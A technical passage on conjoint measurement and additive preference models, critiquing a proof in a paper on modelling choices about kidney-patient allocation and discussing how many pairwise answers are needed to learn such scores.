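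Swapping ranks 5 and 6 repairs the table. Row scores of 0, 2 and 8 and column scores of 0, 4 and 11 then reproduce the whole ranking. There are 42 ways to fill a 3 by 3 table with the ranks 1 to 9 so that they increase along every row and column, and 36 of them can be written as a sum of row and column scores. Such a table is therefore a fairly weak test of additivity, since six out of seven rankings that satisfy independence also satisfy double cancellation.

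### Measuring one feature with another

The proof that a sum exists also gives a recipe for finding it, called a standard sequence. Luce and Suppes compare such a sequence to the centimetre marks on a ruler. Take two features that can vary smoothly, life-years gained and years waiting, and write a patient as (life-years, waiting). Let the move from 1 to 3 years of waiting be the unit. Then ask a person three questions, with invented answers:

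1. How many life-years would make a patient who has waited 1 year tie with (10, 3)? The person answers 12, so (12, 1) ∼ (10, 3).
2. How many would make such a patient tie with (12, 3)? The answer is 15.
3. How many would make such a patient tie with (15, 3)? The answer is 20.

Each step offsets the same two years of waiting, so the steps from 10 to 12, 12 to 15 and 15 to 20 life-years are worth the same. If 10 life-years score 0 and each step adds 1, then 12 score 1, 15 score 2 and 20 score 3. This person values each further year less, which we can infer from their answers without assuming any shape for the function.

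The modeller can then reverse the method and use the step from 10 to 12 life-years to measure waiting. If (10, 6) ties with (12, 3) and (10, 9) ties with (12, 6), the waiting times 1, 3, 6 and 9 score 0, 1, 2 and 3.

These scores predict ties that the person has not yet stated. For example, (15, 3) and (12, 6) both have a total score of 3, so they should tie. The Thomsen condition implies this tie, given that (15, 1) ∼ (10, 6) and (12, 1) ∼ (10, 3). Transitivity and independence alone are not enough to derive it from the answers so far.

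In *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (1960, reprinted in 1983), Debreu takes this step geometrically. A plot of life-years against waiting has three families of curves, which are the vertical lines, the horizontal lines and the curves that join tied patients. If the two axes can be stretched so that the tie curves become parallel straight lines, the stretched axes are the feature scores. Gerhard Thomsen, and later Wilhelm Blaschke more generally, had proved that such a transformation exists when certain small hexagons drawn along the three families always close. Debreu used the same theorem for choice probabilities, the subject of his 1958 paper.

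The recipe needs two further conditions:

- Solvability: if (a, z) ≽ x ≽ (b, z), where a and b are values of one feature and z lists the other values, then some value c of that feature gives (c, z) ∼ x.
- The Archimedean condition: if all the marks of a standard sequence lie strictly between two values, the sequence has finitely many marks.

Solvability guarantees that each question has an answer. It fails for someone who ranks patients by life-years and uses waiting time only to break exact ties. For that person, (20, 1) beats (15, 3) and (10, 1) loses to it, but no number of life-years makes a patient with one year of waiting tie with (15, 3). The condition applies only between two values that already lie on either side of x. A stronger version would require that a large enough advantage on one feature could make up for any disadvantage on another. Bouyssou and Pirlot object that a firm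 choosing investments would then have to find the cocaine market as attractive as software if the profit were large enough. The Archimedean condition ensures that enough equal steps will reach or pass any value, as enough copies of a short rod will pass any length.

Few analysts build scales this way in practice. Bouyssou and Pirlot point out that the questions concern imaginary options and exact ties, and that an error in the first answer carries over into later ones. The theory still supports newer methods. In *Identifying two piecewise linear additive value functions from anonymous preference information*, Auriau, Belahcène and colleagues (2026) study questions that two people answer without anyone recording who gave which answer. One example is what price would make a car with a 400 km range tie with one that costs €30,000 and has a 200 km range. The researchers prove that a finite series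 of questions can recover both people's additive scores, if the answers are exact and each feature's function consists of straight segments with known endpoints.

### Why a third feature helps

The classical theorem has one version for two features and another for three or more. Both assume solvability for every feature.

| | Two features, both of which matter | Three or more features, at least three of which matter |
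|---|---|---|
| A sum exists exactly when the ranking is | complete, transitive, independent and Archimedean, and satisfies the Thomsen condition | complete, transitive, independent and Archimedean |

Complete means that the person can compare any two options. The Thomsen condition is missing from the second column because a third feature allows one to derive it from independence. To see how, write patients as (dependents, life-years, waiting) and suppose that having one dependent happens to be worth exactly one unit. Then (1, 10, 1) ties with both (0, 12, 1) and (0, 10, 3). The missing tie between (0, 15, 3) and (0, 12, 6) follows in three moves:

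1. (0, 15, 3) ∼ (1, 15, 1). One dependent offsets two years of waiting at 10 life-years, so by independence it does so at 15.
2. (1, 15, 1) ∼ (1, 10, 6). This tie holds for patients without dependents, so by independence it holds for patients with one.
3. (1, 10, 6) ∼ (0, 12, 6). One dependent offsets two life-years at 1 year of waiting, so by independence it does so at 6.

Each move uses independence for a different pair of features. With only two features, there is no third to hold fixed while comparing a pair, so independence means only that the order of values within each feature doesn't depend on the value of the other.

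The theorem does not cover everyone who has an additive score. The points scheme for the two kidney patients at the start was additive by construction, but it violates solvability because dependents earned either 0 or 1.5 points and nothing in between. Any such threshold can leave a gap that no value of the feature fills. The people whose thresholds Cousins and colleagues want to capture may therefore have additive scores, even though the classical theorem can't establish this. Most short lists of options also violate solvability, including the 81 profiles in one of the kidney datasets.

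### Common unit, separate origins

When the theorem applies, the scores are nearly unique. If h₁, …, h_d and g₁, …, g_d both reproduce the ranking, then

hᵢ = αgᵢ + βᵢ for every feature i,

where α is positive and the same for all features, while each feature can have its own βᵢ. Luce and Tukey, in an abstract that *Fundamental Measurement* reprints, speak of "interval scales which have a common unit". Calendars work similarly. Two calendars can number the years from different events and still agree on how long a reign lasted.

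The common unit makes steps on different features comparable. For the person above, going from 10 to 20 life-years is worth three times as much as going from 1 to 3 years of waiting, whichever scores one uses. Because the origins are separate, it is meaningless to ask whether 10 life-years score more than 3 years of waiting. Bouyssou and Pirlot also warn against asking people which feature is "more important". The answer depends on how far each feature varies, and the theory defines values only for particular steps. This is a problem for interviews like those in the kidney study, where participants gave relative weights for whole features. Someone who ranks life-years above waiting may be thinking of a gap of ten life-years or a gap of one.

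### Short lists of options

On a finite list, standard sequences fail because exact ties between steps are rare. Other conditions are needed, and no fixed number of them is enough. Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg discovered this difficulty in 1959 while studying rankings of events by likelihood. An event built from five possible outcomes includes or excludes each one, so it is an option with five yes-or-no features.

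Their kind of counterexample is easy to build. Give the five features 0.9, 2, 2.9, 3.9 and 6 points and rank all 32 combinations by their totals. The combination {1, 3, 4} has 7.7 points and {2, 5} has 8, and no other combination lies between them. Now swap these two in the ranking. The new ranking is still transitive, since the two were neighbours. It is also still independent, because independence only links comparisons in which the options share a value, and these two options differ on all five features. But four of its comparisons are now as follows:

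| Higher | Lower |
|---|---|
| {4} | {1, 3} |
| {2, 3} | {1, 4} |
| {1, 5} | {3, 4} |
| {1, 3, 4} | {2, 5} |

Features 1, 3 and 4 appear twice in each column, and features 2 and 5 appear once, so any additive score gives the two columns the same total. But each entry on the left must score more than the entry beside it on the right, which would make the left total larger. Therefore no additive score can reproduce this ranking, and showing this requires all four comparisons.

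The general cancellation condition extends this argument to m comparisons. Suppose options x¹, …, xᵐ and y¹, …, yᵐ are such that, for each feature, the x's have the same values as the y's, possibly in a different order. If xⁱ ≽ yⁱ for every i from 1 to m − 1, then xᵐ must not rank strictly above yᵐ. The case m = 2 gives independence, and m = 3 includes double cancellation. Dana Scott proved in 1964 that a complete ranking of a finite list of options can be written as a sum over features exactly when it satisfies the condition for every m.

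Scott's proof treats each comparison as a linear inequality in the unknown feature scores. Either some scores satisfy all the inequalities, or adding some of the inequalities, possibly with repetitions, gives a contradiction. The shortest contradiction can be arbitrarily long. Bouyssou and Pirlot report that for every m ≥ 2, some finite list has a ranking that satisfies the condition for m comparisons but violates it for m + 1. So no finite set of these conditions guarantees, for every finite list, that the ranking can be written as a sum over features.

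For any particular list, though, a computer can settle the question by linear programming, a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities. A complete ranking of the 81 kidney profiles without ties would give 80 inequalities between neighbours and only 8 unknowns, two for each of the four features, with each feature's lowest value fixed at 0. This is a very small problem for a computer, but the answer applies only to those 81 profiles.

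A finite ranking also leaves the scores less certain. In the repaired table of nine patients, the rows could score 0, 2 and 8 with columns of 0, 4 and 11, or 0, 1 and 8 with columns of 0, 4 and 11.5. Both choices give the same ranking, but a first dependent is worth a quarter as much as three dependents under the first choice and an eighth as much under the second. *Unique finite conjoint measurement* began the study of when a finite ranking fixes such ratios.

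### What strength of preference adds

Even a perfect ranking of infinitely many options can't show whether features interact in the score itself. Suppose that a person scores patients at 0.1 per life-year and doubles the score if the patient has dependents. This is a product, and dependents are worth more to a patient with more years to gain. But the logarithm of a product is a sum, and taking logarithms doesn't change the order:

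| Patient | Product score | Its logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| No dependents, 5 life-years | 0.5 | −0.69 |
| Dependents, 5 life-years | 1.0 | 0 |
| No dependents, 15 life-years | 1.5 | 0.41 |
| Dependents, 15 life-years | 3.0 | 1.10 |

Dependents add 0.5 to the product score of a patient who gains five years and 1.5 to that of one who gains fifteen, but they add 0.69 to the logarithm of either score. Bouyssou and Pirlot make the same point about products and sums in general, and add that the two are no longer equivalent if the score must also reflect differences in preference.

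James Dyer and Rakesh Sarin worked out the theory for such scores in 1979. They assumed that people can compare improvements as well as options, such as whether going from y to x is a bigger improvement than going from w to v. A feature is difference independent of the others if a given change in it is an equally large improvement whatever fixed values the others have. In the example, a person would have to consider dependents an equally strong reason at five life-years and at fifteen.

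Dyer and Sarin showed that when three or more features satisfy preferential independence and at least one of them is difference independent, the score u that measures strength of preference is a sum over features, given technical conditions like those above. By the classical theorem, the ranking comes from some sum V. Since u gives the same ranking, u = φ(V) for some increasing function φ. A given change in the difference independent feature moves V by a fixed amount, and it must also move u by a fixed amount, whatever the starting value of V. If φ is continuous, it must therefore be a straight line, so u is a sum too. They also studied a weaker condition, under which the other features may change the size of improvements but not their order. This condition allows product forms such as the one in the table.

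Choice probabilities can be used to test this without asking people to judge improvements directly. When two patients would gain the same number of life-years, a difference-of-scores model with an additive score gives the same probability of choosing the one with dependents over the one without, whatever that number is. With a logistic σ, the person with the product score picks the patient with dependents 62 percent of the time when both would gain five years and 82 percent when both would gain fifteen. An additive score can reproduce that person's ranking exactly, but not both of these probabilities. Noninteractive compositionality, the axiom from which Cousins and colleagues aim to derive a sum, also concerns choice probabilities rather than only a ranking.

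## Do the newer axioms force the score to be a sum?

Cousins and colleagues add one axiom to get from a difference of scores to an additive score. As they word it, the axiom is too weak, because some people satisfy it even though the effect of one feature on their choices depends on the others. A small change of wording fixes this and shortens the proof.

The axiom is noninteractive compositionality. Take any option x. Change one of its features to get x′, change a different feature of x to get x″, and make both changes to get x‴. The axiom requires that

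H(x, x‴) can be computed from H(x, x′) and H(x, x″).

Suppose x is a kidney patient, x′ is the same patient with one more dependent, and x″ is the same patient with more life-years to gain. The axiom is that if we know how often a person picks x over each of these two, we can work out how often they pick x over a patient with both advantages. Item 3 of Theorem 3.4 states that this axiom and the earlier three together imply h(x) = h₁(x₁) + … + h_d(x_d).

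Unlike weak transitivity, the axiom doesn't specify which function to use. On the strictest reading, a single function g must work for every starting option and every pair of features. On a looser reading, g could vary with the starting option, and the axiom would exclude fewer people.

Even on the strict reading, the axiom excludes one of the kidney interviewees. As interpreted so far, she gives 0.1 points per life-year gained, and 1.5 points for having dependents only if the patient would gain at least ten years. Suppose σ is logistic and the original patient has no dependents and would gain five years. Adding a dependent makes no difference to her, so she picks the original patient over the changed one with probability 0.50. Raising the gain to fifteen years instead lowers this to 0.27, and making both changes lowers it to 0.08. Now suppose the original patient has one dependent and would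 gain ten years. Adding a second dependent gives 0.50 and raising the gain to twenty years gives 0.27, as before, but making both changes also gives 0.27. The function g would have to turn the same two inputs into both 0.08 and 0.27, which is impossible, so she violates the axiom.

### The step "because of symmetry"

Write D(x, y) for the gap h(x) − h(y), which exists by the first three axioms. Cousins and colleagues first try to prove a lemma, that the gaps from two separate changes add up:

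D(x, x‴) = D(x, x′) + D(x, x″).

The argument has three steps:

1. Two routes lead from x to x‴. Going through x′ gives D(x, x‴) = D(x, x′) + D(x′, x‴), and going through x″ gives D(x, x‴) = D(x, x″) + D(x″, x‴).
2. The average of the two routes is D(x, x‴) = ½[D(x, x′) + D(x, x″)] + ½[D(x′, x‴) + D(x″, x‴)].
3. The two brackets are equal, so D(x, x‴) equals the first bracket, which is the lemma.

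Steps 1 and 2 are correct for every score, additive or not, so if the new axiom forces the score to be a sum, it must do so in step 3. The paper argues in that step that the axiom can hold only if the brackets are equal, "because of symmetry", since the same must be true after swapping x and x‴.

But if we write out the brackets in terms of h, their equality means that h(x) + h(x‴) = h(x′) + h(x″), which is the lemma itself, so the step assumes what it should prove. Swapping x and x‴ gives only a weaker result, that g can also compute the effect of undoing both changes from x‴, given the effects of undoing each one separately. A function can do this in both directions without making the brackets equal.

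### Adding tickets instead of scores

The following example, which is not in the paper, satisfies all four axioms without an additive score. Suppose that a person chooses between patients as if by drawing a ticket. Each patient has a tickets for dependents and b tickets for life-years, where a and b can be any positive numbers. With S = a + b, the person picks x over y with probability

H(x, y) = S(x) / (S(x) + S(y)).

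This is a Bradley-Terry model in which each patient's strength is their number of tickets, so the score is log(a + b). Swapping the patients gives the complementary probability. Odds multiply along a chain, so weak transitivity holds, with the corrected continuity condition. Codomain span holds because the total number of tickets can be any positive number.

Start from a patient with one ticket for each feature, written (1, 1):

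| Change | New patient | Total tickets | Probability of choosing (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependents | (2, 1) | 3 | 2/5 = 0.400 |
| Life-years | (1, 3) | 4 | 2/6 = 0.333 |
| Both | (2, 3) | 5 | 2/7 = 0.286 |

The last probability follows from the other two by a fixed rule:

g(p, q) = 1 / (1/p + 1/q − 2).

Here 1/(2.5 + 3 − 2) = 1/3.5 = 2/7. The rule holds for any starting patient because the tickets gained from the two changes add up, so S(x‴) = S(x′) + S(x″) − S(x). Dividing by S(x) and substituting S(x′)/S(x) = 1/p − 1 gives the formula. The example therefore meets even the strictest reading of the axiom.

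The same change to dependents has a different effect for a patient with three tickets for life-years. The person picks (1, 3) over (2, 3) with probability 4/9, or 0.444, but picks (1, 1) over (2, 1) with probability 0.400. An additive score would make the two probabilities equal, so no additive score can match this person's choices, whatever σ is.

The rule also satisfies symmetry. Starting from (2, 3) and undoing the changes one at a time gives probabilities of 5/9 and 5/8 for keeping (2, 3), and g turns these into 5/7, the correct probability of choosing (2, 3) over (1, 1). But the two brackets in the proof are −1.10 and −0.73. If the lemma were true, the person would pick (1, 1) over (2, 3) with probability 0.25 rather than 0.286.

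Adding a third feature helps in the classical theorem on rankings, but it doesn't help here. If we add tickets for years waiting, the same g still works for every pair of features. Checking the classical conditions wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the person ranks patients by their total number of tickets, which is a sum.

In practice a modeller could easily miss the difference. It would take about 1,000 answers to each of the two questions to get a standard error half as large as the difference between 0.400 and 0.444. The average participant in each of the paper's kidney studies gave fewer than 400 usable answers in total.

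### Every smooth score that the axiom allows

How far can people who satisfy the axiom be from an additive score? One can work this out exactly for two features with values a and b, if the score h(a, b) varies smoothly and each feature always matters. In terms of scores, the axiom makes h(x‴) − h(x) a fixed function of h(x′) − h(x) and h(x″) − h(x). Shrinking both changes towards zero then gives

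∂²h/∂a∂b = κ × ∂h/∂a × ∂h/∂b,

where κ is the same number everywhere because the function is the same everywhere. If κ is 0, the mixed derivative on the left is 0 and h is a sum. Otherwise, differentiating e^(−κh) shows that its mixed derivative is 0, so e^(−κh) is a sum.

The axiom therefore leaves exactly one number open. With a logistic σ, the cases κ = −1, 0 and 1 include these three people:

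| κ | Strength | (1, 1) over (2, 1) | (1, 3) over (2, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | a + b | 0.400 | 0.444 |
| 0 | a × b | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1 | ab / (a + b) | 0.429 | 0.385 |

Multiplying strengths is the same as adding scores, so only the person in the middle row has an additive score. For the person in the top row, improving one feature matters less when the patient already does well on the other, while for the person in the bottom row it matters more. The axiom rules out the interviewee's sudden change at ten years but still allows features to interact in a regular way.

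The calculation also shows that item 3 is correct as worded, at least for smooth scores, if each feature can reach every probability by itself from any starting option. Codomain span requires less, because it lets the whole profile change to reach a given probability. Under the stronger condition, if κ were not 0, e^(−κh) would have the form u(a) + v(b), and changes in a alone could bring it arbitrarily close to 0 for every b. The lower limit of u would then be −v(b) for every b, so v would be constant and the second feature would never matter. Therefore κ must be 0. This argument doesn't apply to the ticket-drawer, because a patient with b tickets for life-years can't fall below b tickets through a change in dependents.

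This condition is implausible for real features. It requires that enough dependents could outweigh any difference in life-years, and that no feature has only a few values. It is better to change the axiom.

### The repair

The simplest repair is to require that the effect of changing one feature not depend on the others:

H((a, z), (b, z)) = H((a, w), (b, w))

for any two values a and b of one feature and any values z and w of the rest. This is the counterpart of difference independence for choice probabilities. A modeller can explain it to a participant without mentioning scores: if two patients differ only in dependents, the number of life-years they would both gain should not affect how often you choose each.

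To prove that the score is now a sum, pick any profile r as a reference and turn it into x one feature at a time. By the repaired axiom, the change in score at step i depends only on the old value rᵢ and the new value xᵢ. Since rᵢ never varies, we can call this change hᵢ(xᵢ). Adding up the steps gives

h(x) = h(r) + h₁(x₁) + … + h_d(x_d).

The constant h(r) cancels in every comparison. Conversely, any additive score satisfies the repaired axiom because the terms for shared values cancel. So if comparisons depend on a difference of scores, the axiom is equivalent to additivity.

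A modeller can leave one feature out of the check. If changes to all the other features have constant effects, the same steps separate those features from the score, and the remainder depends only on the omitted feature.

Another repair, closer to the original wording, keeps x, x′, x″ and x‴ but requires g to be the function f from weak transitivity. Two changes to one option then combine in the same way as two comparisons in a chain. If σ is logistic, this means the odds multiply. For the ticket-drawer, odds of 2 to 3 and 1 to 2 would combine to 1 to 3, a probability of 0.25, so the observed 0.286 would violate the axiom. Given the first three axioms, the two repairs are equivalent, since both make the gaps add.

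Cousins and colleagues may have had something like this in mind. They describe noninteractive compositionality as characterising a generalised additive model, which is a sum of one-feature functions of any shape. But they also call it weaker than additive utility, and in another version of the paper they stress that it works "without specifying any particular relationship" between the separate and joint effects. These descriptions are incompatible, because once the first three axioms hold, any axiom that guarantees an additive score must be at least as strong as additivity. The published conference version contains the faulty step, and no erratum or reply seems to have appeared by October 2026.

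The mistake affects the researchers' claim that a sum follows from the axioms, but not the paper's reported accuracy, because they fitted sums directly. They don't expect the axiom to hold for everyone, and they allow that a person may satisfy it in only some decisions.

### Context features

Cousins and colleagues have a fifth axiom, conditionally interactive compositionality, for cases where features interact in people's preferences. The modeller names a set of context features, ω, and the axiom requires the same thing as noninteractive compositionality, but only when both changes are to features outside ω. The score is still a sum, but the function for each feature may depend on the values of the context features (Theorem 3.4, item 4).

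Theorem 3.6 describes the result as a decision tree with an additive model in each leaf. The tree first sorts patients by their context features, and the leaf they reach determines how many points their other features earn. If we add the earlier 0.6 points for a wait of more than six years to the interviewee's rule and take life-years as the context feature, her tree needs only one split to score the other two features:

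| Life-years gained | Any dependents | Waiting more than 6 years |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 10 or more | 1.5 | 0.6 |

She also gives 0.1 points for each life-year itself. The formula in Theorem 3.6 has no separate term for this, so the points have to go into the function of some other feature. If they go into the function for waiting, a patient who would gain twelve years gets 1.2 points for a short wait and 1.8 for a long one. The predictions are right, but anyone who inspected that function would find the value of life-years mixed in with the value of waiting. A separate term for the context features would avoid this without changing any prediction.

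The theorem also doesn't limit the size of the tree, so keeping it small is a further assumption. Each combination of context values can have its own additive model, which means a context feature that varies smoothly could need infinitely many leaves.

A person's choices also do not always reveal which feature is the context. The interviewee's rule gives exactly the same scores if we make dependents the context feature instead. Each life-year then earns 0.1 points for all patients, and the score jumps by 1.5 points at ten years for patients with dependents. The two descriptions differ in whether she first considers how long a patient will live or whether the patient has children. No set of pairwise choices could distinguish them, although anyone modelling a person's reasoning should choose between them.

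Item 4 relies on the same faulty step, and a version of the ticket example refutes it. Let a patient's strength be c(a + b), where the multiplier c depends on a context feature. As long as the context stays fixed, the two changes combine by the same g as before, but within each leaf the person adds tickets rather than scores. The repair is to require that, for patients who share the same context, the effect of changing one outside feature not depend on the other outside features. The proof in the previous subsection then applies separately in each leaf and gives

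h(x) = k(context) + a sum over the features outside ω,

where both k and the functions in the sum may vary from leaf to leaf. Comparisons between patients in different leaves cause no trouble because the first three axioms have already given all patients scores on one scale.

Each additional context feature makes the axiom weaker. With four features and no context, it covers six pairs of features. One context feature leaves three pairs, two leave one pair, and three leave none. The axiom concerns changes to two different features outside ω, so when fewer than two features lie outside, it demands nothing and everyone satisfies it. The score can then be any function at all. If dependents and life-years are the only features, naming either as context allows every possible interaction between them. (If all features are in ω, the sum in Theorem 3.6 has no terms and would give every patient the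 same score, which is clearly not what the theorem intends.)

### Linear and monotone models

Theorem 3.6 also derives several familiar models by adding assumptions. The strongest is what the paper calls σ-linearity, which requires that there be weights w₁, …, w_d such that

σ⁻¹(H(x, y)) = w₁(x₁ − y₁) + … + w_d(x_d − y_d).

With a logistic σ, this is logistic regression on the differences between the two options' features. With a cumulative normal σ, it is probit regression. The assumption already contains the whole model, so there is little left to derive. We can replace it with a condition on choices by adding to the repaired axiom that equal steps along a feature have equal effects wherever they start. For a feature with whole-number values, such as the number of dependents, this makes the function a weight times the number. For a feature that varies smoothly, the function must also be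 continuous. The interviewees who count dependents as "any or none" violate the equal-steps condition.

Monotonicity is a milder assumption. It requires that if every feature of x is less than or equal to the same feature of y, the person chooses x at most half the time. The modeller must first reverse features such as drinks per day, where a higher number counts against the patient. Comparing two patients who differ in only one feature then shows that the function for that feature never decreases. Functions with thresholds or diminishing returns can satisfy this.

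| Assumptions beyond a difference of scores | Score |
|---|---|
| σ-linearity | weighted sum of the feature values |
| Constant effects (the repaired axiom) and monotonicity | sum of functions that never fall |
| Monotonicity alone | any function that never falls when a feature rises |

The gap in the proof of Theorem 3.4 affects only some of these results. σ-linearity gives a weighted sum without noninteractive compositionality, and the last row doesn't use that axiom either. The sum of functions in the middle row and the tree both need the repair. Adding monotonicity to the original axiom wouldn't fix the proof, because the ticket-drawer never prefers a patient with fewer tickets and so already satisfies monotonicity.

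Logistic regression with non-negative weights satisfies all the assumptions in the table. A modeller who uses it therefore assumes constant effects and monotonicity as well as linearity, and can relax them one at a time if a participant objects.

### Older models of interaction

Decision theorists had several ways of letting features interact long before this work. They differ in the judgments that they take as data and in the interactions that they allow. The interviewee with the ten-year condition is a useful test:

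| Model | Data | Form | Fits the interviewee? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context features, with the repair | choice probabilities | a separate additive score for each context | yes |
| Generalised additive independence | choices between lotteries | sum over groups of features, which may overlap | yes |
| Multilinear utility | choices between lotteries | sum of products of one-feature utilities | no |
| Polynomial conjoint measurement | a ranking | sums and products that use each feature once | no |

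Generalised additive independence (GAI) goes back to Peter Fishburn in 1967, according to *On the decomposition of Generalized Additive Independence models* (2016). A GAI model uses one function per group of features instead of one per feature, and a feature may belong to several groups. The order of preference among a feature's values can reverse when another feature changes, as when a diner prefers red wine with beef but white with fish.

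The theory defines utility through lotteries. *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* (2012) explains the usual method, in which the best option has utility 1 and the worst has utility 0. If a person is indifferent between an option x and a gamble that gives the best option with probability p and the worst otherwise, then x has utility p.

Lotteries can also test whether features interact. Suppose one sealed file is equally likely to belong to a patient with dependents who would gain fifteen years or to a patient without dependents who would gain five. A second file is equally likely to belong to a patient with dependents who would gain five years or to a patient without dependents who would gain fifteen. Each file has a 50 percent chance of dependents and a 50 percent chance of fifteen years, so a person with an additive utility must find them equally good. If the interviewee's points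 are her utilities, the first file is worth 1.75 to her on average and the second 1.0, leaving out waiting time. She prefers the first file, so dependents and life-years must belong in the same group.

In 1995 Fahiem Bacchus and Adam Grove studied when two features are additive once a third is held fixed, in *Graphical Models for Preference and Utility* (2013 reissue). They show that this conditional additive independence holds exactly when the utility has a particular additive form. For features a and b with c held fixed, the form is

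u(a, b, c) = f(a, c) + g(b, c).

The repaired model also has this form when c is its only context feature. In general, a model with context set ω is a GAI model in which each group consists of ω and one feature outside ω. Bacchus and Grove compare their decomposition to how a Bayesian network (a diagram of which variables depend on which) breaks a large probability distribution into a product of smaller parts.

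GAI can describe some interactions more compactly. Suppose dependents interact with life-years, and drinking interacts with past crimes. A GAI model needs one group for each pair. In the model of Cousins and colleagues, two features outside the context can't interact, so the context must contain at least one feature from each pair. With life-years and crimes as context, the model would have two functions of three features each and would allow interactions that the person doesn't have. But a tree with a few additive models is probably easier for a participant to read than a list of overlapping groups.

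Groups of features can also follow the structure of a task. In *Decomposition Strategies for Constructive Preference Elicitation* (2017), a user builds a complex configuration part by part. The utility is a sum over the parts when they share no features, and it is still a GAI utility when they share some.

Monotonicity is harder to enforce when features interact. For ten features with three values each, an additive score needs only 20 constraints, two per feature. A general score needs 393,660, because raising a feature by one level must not lower the score at any combination of the other nine features. *On the decomposition of Generalized Additive Independence models* notes that fitting such models can quickly become intractable. For models whose groups contain at most two features, the paper proves that every monotone utility can be written as a sum of monotone terms. Constraints on single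 features and pairs are then enough, and in this example there are fewer than 600 of them. A model with one context feature has groups of at most two features, so the result applies to it.

Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa gave a more restrictive model in their 1976 book on decisions with several objectives. They call a feature utility independent if a person's choices between lotteries over that feature don't depend on the fixed values of the others. When every feature has this property, the utility is multilinear. For two features this means

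u(a, b) = k₁u₁(a) + k₂u₂(b) + k₁₂u₁(a)u₂(b).

A single number, k₁₂, describes the whole interaction. The person who gives 0.1 points per life-year and doubles the total for dependents has such a utility, because dependents stretch the scale for life-years without changing its shape. The interviewee doesn't, because her utility rises evenly with life-years for patients without dependents but jumps at ten years for patients with them. No stretching or shifting turns one of these curves into the other. A context feature, by contrast, may completely change the shape of another feature's function.

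Polynomial conjoint measurement, which Amos Tversky and David Krantz developed in the late 1960s, uses only a ranking to find which formulas of sums and products can reproduce it, where each feature may appear only once. Three features A, P and U allow eight such formulas: A + P + U, A × P × U, three like (A + P) × U and three like A × P + U. Each type has its own cancellation conditions, so a researcher can test which type fits a ranking. If all values are positive, A + P + U and A × P × U fit the same rankings, as the earlier logarithm example showed.

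The interviewee's ranking doesn't fit any of the eight formulas. With waiting time held fixed, each formula reduces to a sum or a product of one function of dependents and one of life-years. A sum doesn't fit because her ranking violates preferential independence. A product can make dependents irrelevant at both five and seven life-years only if the function of life-years is zero at both, but then a patient who would gain five years would tie with one who would gain seven, and she ranks the patient who would gain seven higher.

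## What does the structure give a learner?

A score that breaks down by feature has far fewer unknowns than one that doesn't, so a learner can estimate it from fewer answers. One of the kidney studies that Cousins and colleagues used has 81 patient profiles, with four features of three values each. The table shows how many numbers a learner would have to estimate for these profiles under each form of model. All rows except the first are for a modeller who knows σ.

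| Model | Unknowns | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Complementarity only | 3,240 | one probability for each of the 81 × 80 / 2 pairs |
| Unrestricted score | 80 | one score per profile, less one because only gaps matter |
| Additive score with one context feature | 20 | 3 contexts × 3 other features × 2 steps, plus 2 steps for the context itself |
| Additive score | 8 | 4 features × 2 steps |
| Linear score | 4 | one weight per feature |

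The largest drop is from 3,240 to 80. Cousins and colleagues point out that n options generally have n(n − 1)/2 free probabilities, but only n − 1 under weak transitivity. One can link all the options with n − 1 comparisons and compute every other probability along the resulting chains. Context features quickly reverse the later reductions. Two raise the count to 44, and three raise it to 80, at which point the additive form no longer restricts the score.

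Participants in this study gave about 383 usable answers each on average, and the researchers trained each model on 70 percent of them, or about 268. That is one answer for every twelve pairs of patients, or about three answers per unknown for an unrestricted score, 13 for an additive score with one context feature and 34 for a plain additive score. The researchers penalised differences between a feature's functions in different contexts, which pulled the context model towards the plain additive one.

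### How many answers are enough?

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, give a guarantee for linear scores. They assume that the features are known, that features and weights are bounded, and that the answers follow a Bradley-Terry model. Let w be the true weights and ŵ the weights that make the n observed answers most likely. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

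‖ŵ − w‖_Σ ≤ C √((d + log(1/δ)) / n),

where d is the number of features and C is a constant. The left side is the typical (root-mean-square) error in the predicted gap between two options, over the pairs in the data.

This bound also applies to additive scores on a finite list. If we replace the number of dependents with two yes-or-no features, "at least one" and "at least two", any function of 0, 1 or 2 dependents becomes a weighted sum. An additive score on the 81 profiles is then a linear score with d = 8. Similarly, d is 20 with one context feature and 80 for an unrestricted score. With δ = 0.05, the number of answers given by the bound is about seven and a half times as large for an unrestricted score as for an additive one.

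As a statistical rule of thumb, if the model is right, fitting p unknowns to n answers adds about p/(2n) to the expected loss on new comparisons of the same sort. A model that always predicts 50 percent has a loss of 0.69. With 268 answers, the added loss is 0.015 for the additive score, 0.037 with a context feature and 0.15 for the unrestricted score, though the last figure is unreliable because there are only three answers per unknown. Fitting a context feature therefore adds about 0.022 to this learner's expected loss, so the feature is worth including only if it improves the fit by more than that.

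For features that vary smoothly, the closest result comes from ordinary regression, where the learner sees noisy scores rather than choices. Charles Stone proved in 1985 that an additive function of many features is about as easy to learn as a function of one feature. With four features and twice-differentiable functions, cutting the squared error to a tenth takes about 18 times as much data for an additive function and 100 times as much for an unrestricted one.

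### What the answers determine

If σ is known and the score is additive, a person's choice probabilities determine the size of every step in every feature's function. For the 81 profiles, eight probabilities are enough, each from a comparison between two profiles that differ by one step in one feature. A ranking would not determine the common unit of the scores.

A perfectly consistent person tells the learner less. If someone always picks the patient with the higher linear score, with weight w₁ on dependents and w₂ on decades of life gained, and each feature has three equally spaced values, the answers show only whether w₁/w₂ lies above or below ½, 1 and 2. People with ratios of 1.1 and 1.9 would answer every possible question identically. When a Bradley-Terry model is fitted to such answers, the loss keeps falling as all the weights grow in proportion, so the estimates grow without bound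 unless the modeller caps them. The size of the learned scores then reflects the cap.

In this example the learner can predict the answers perfectly without knowing the weights. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) studies predicting answers and recovering weights separately. It shows that a learner who doesn't choose the questions can efficiently learn to predict new answers, even with some noise if the data are well behaved. But for many distributions of questions, this learner can't recover the weights without strong modelling assumptions, even if the answers contain no errors. A learner who chooses the questions can do both. The result about recovering weights doesn't contradict Zhu and colleagues, who assume logistic noise and measure the error only over the pairs in the data.

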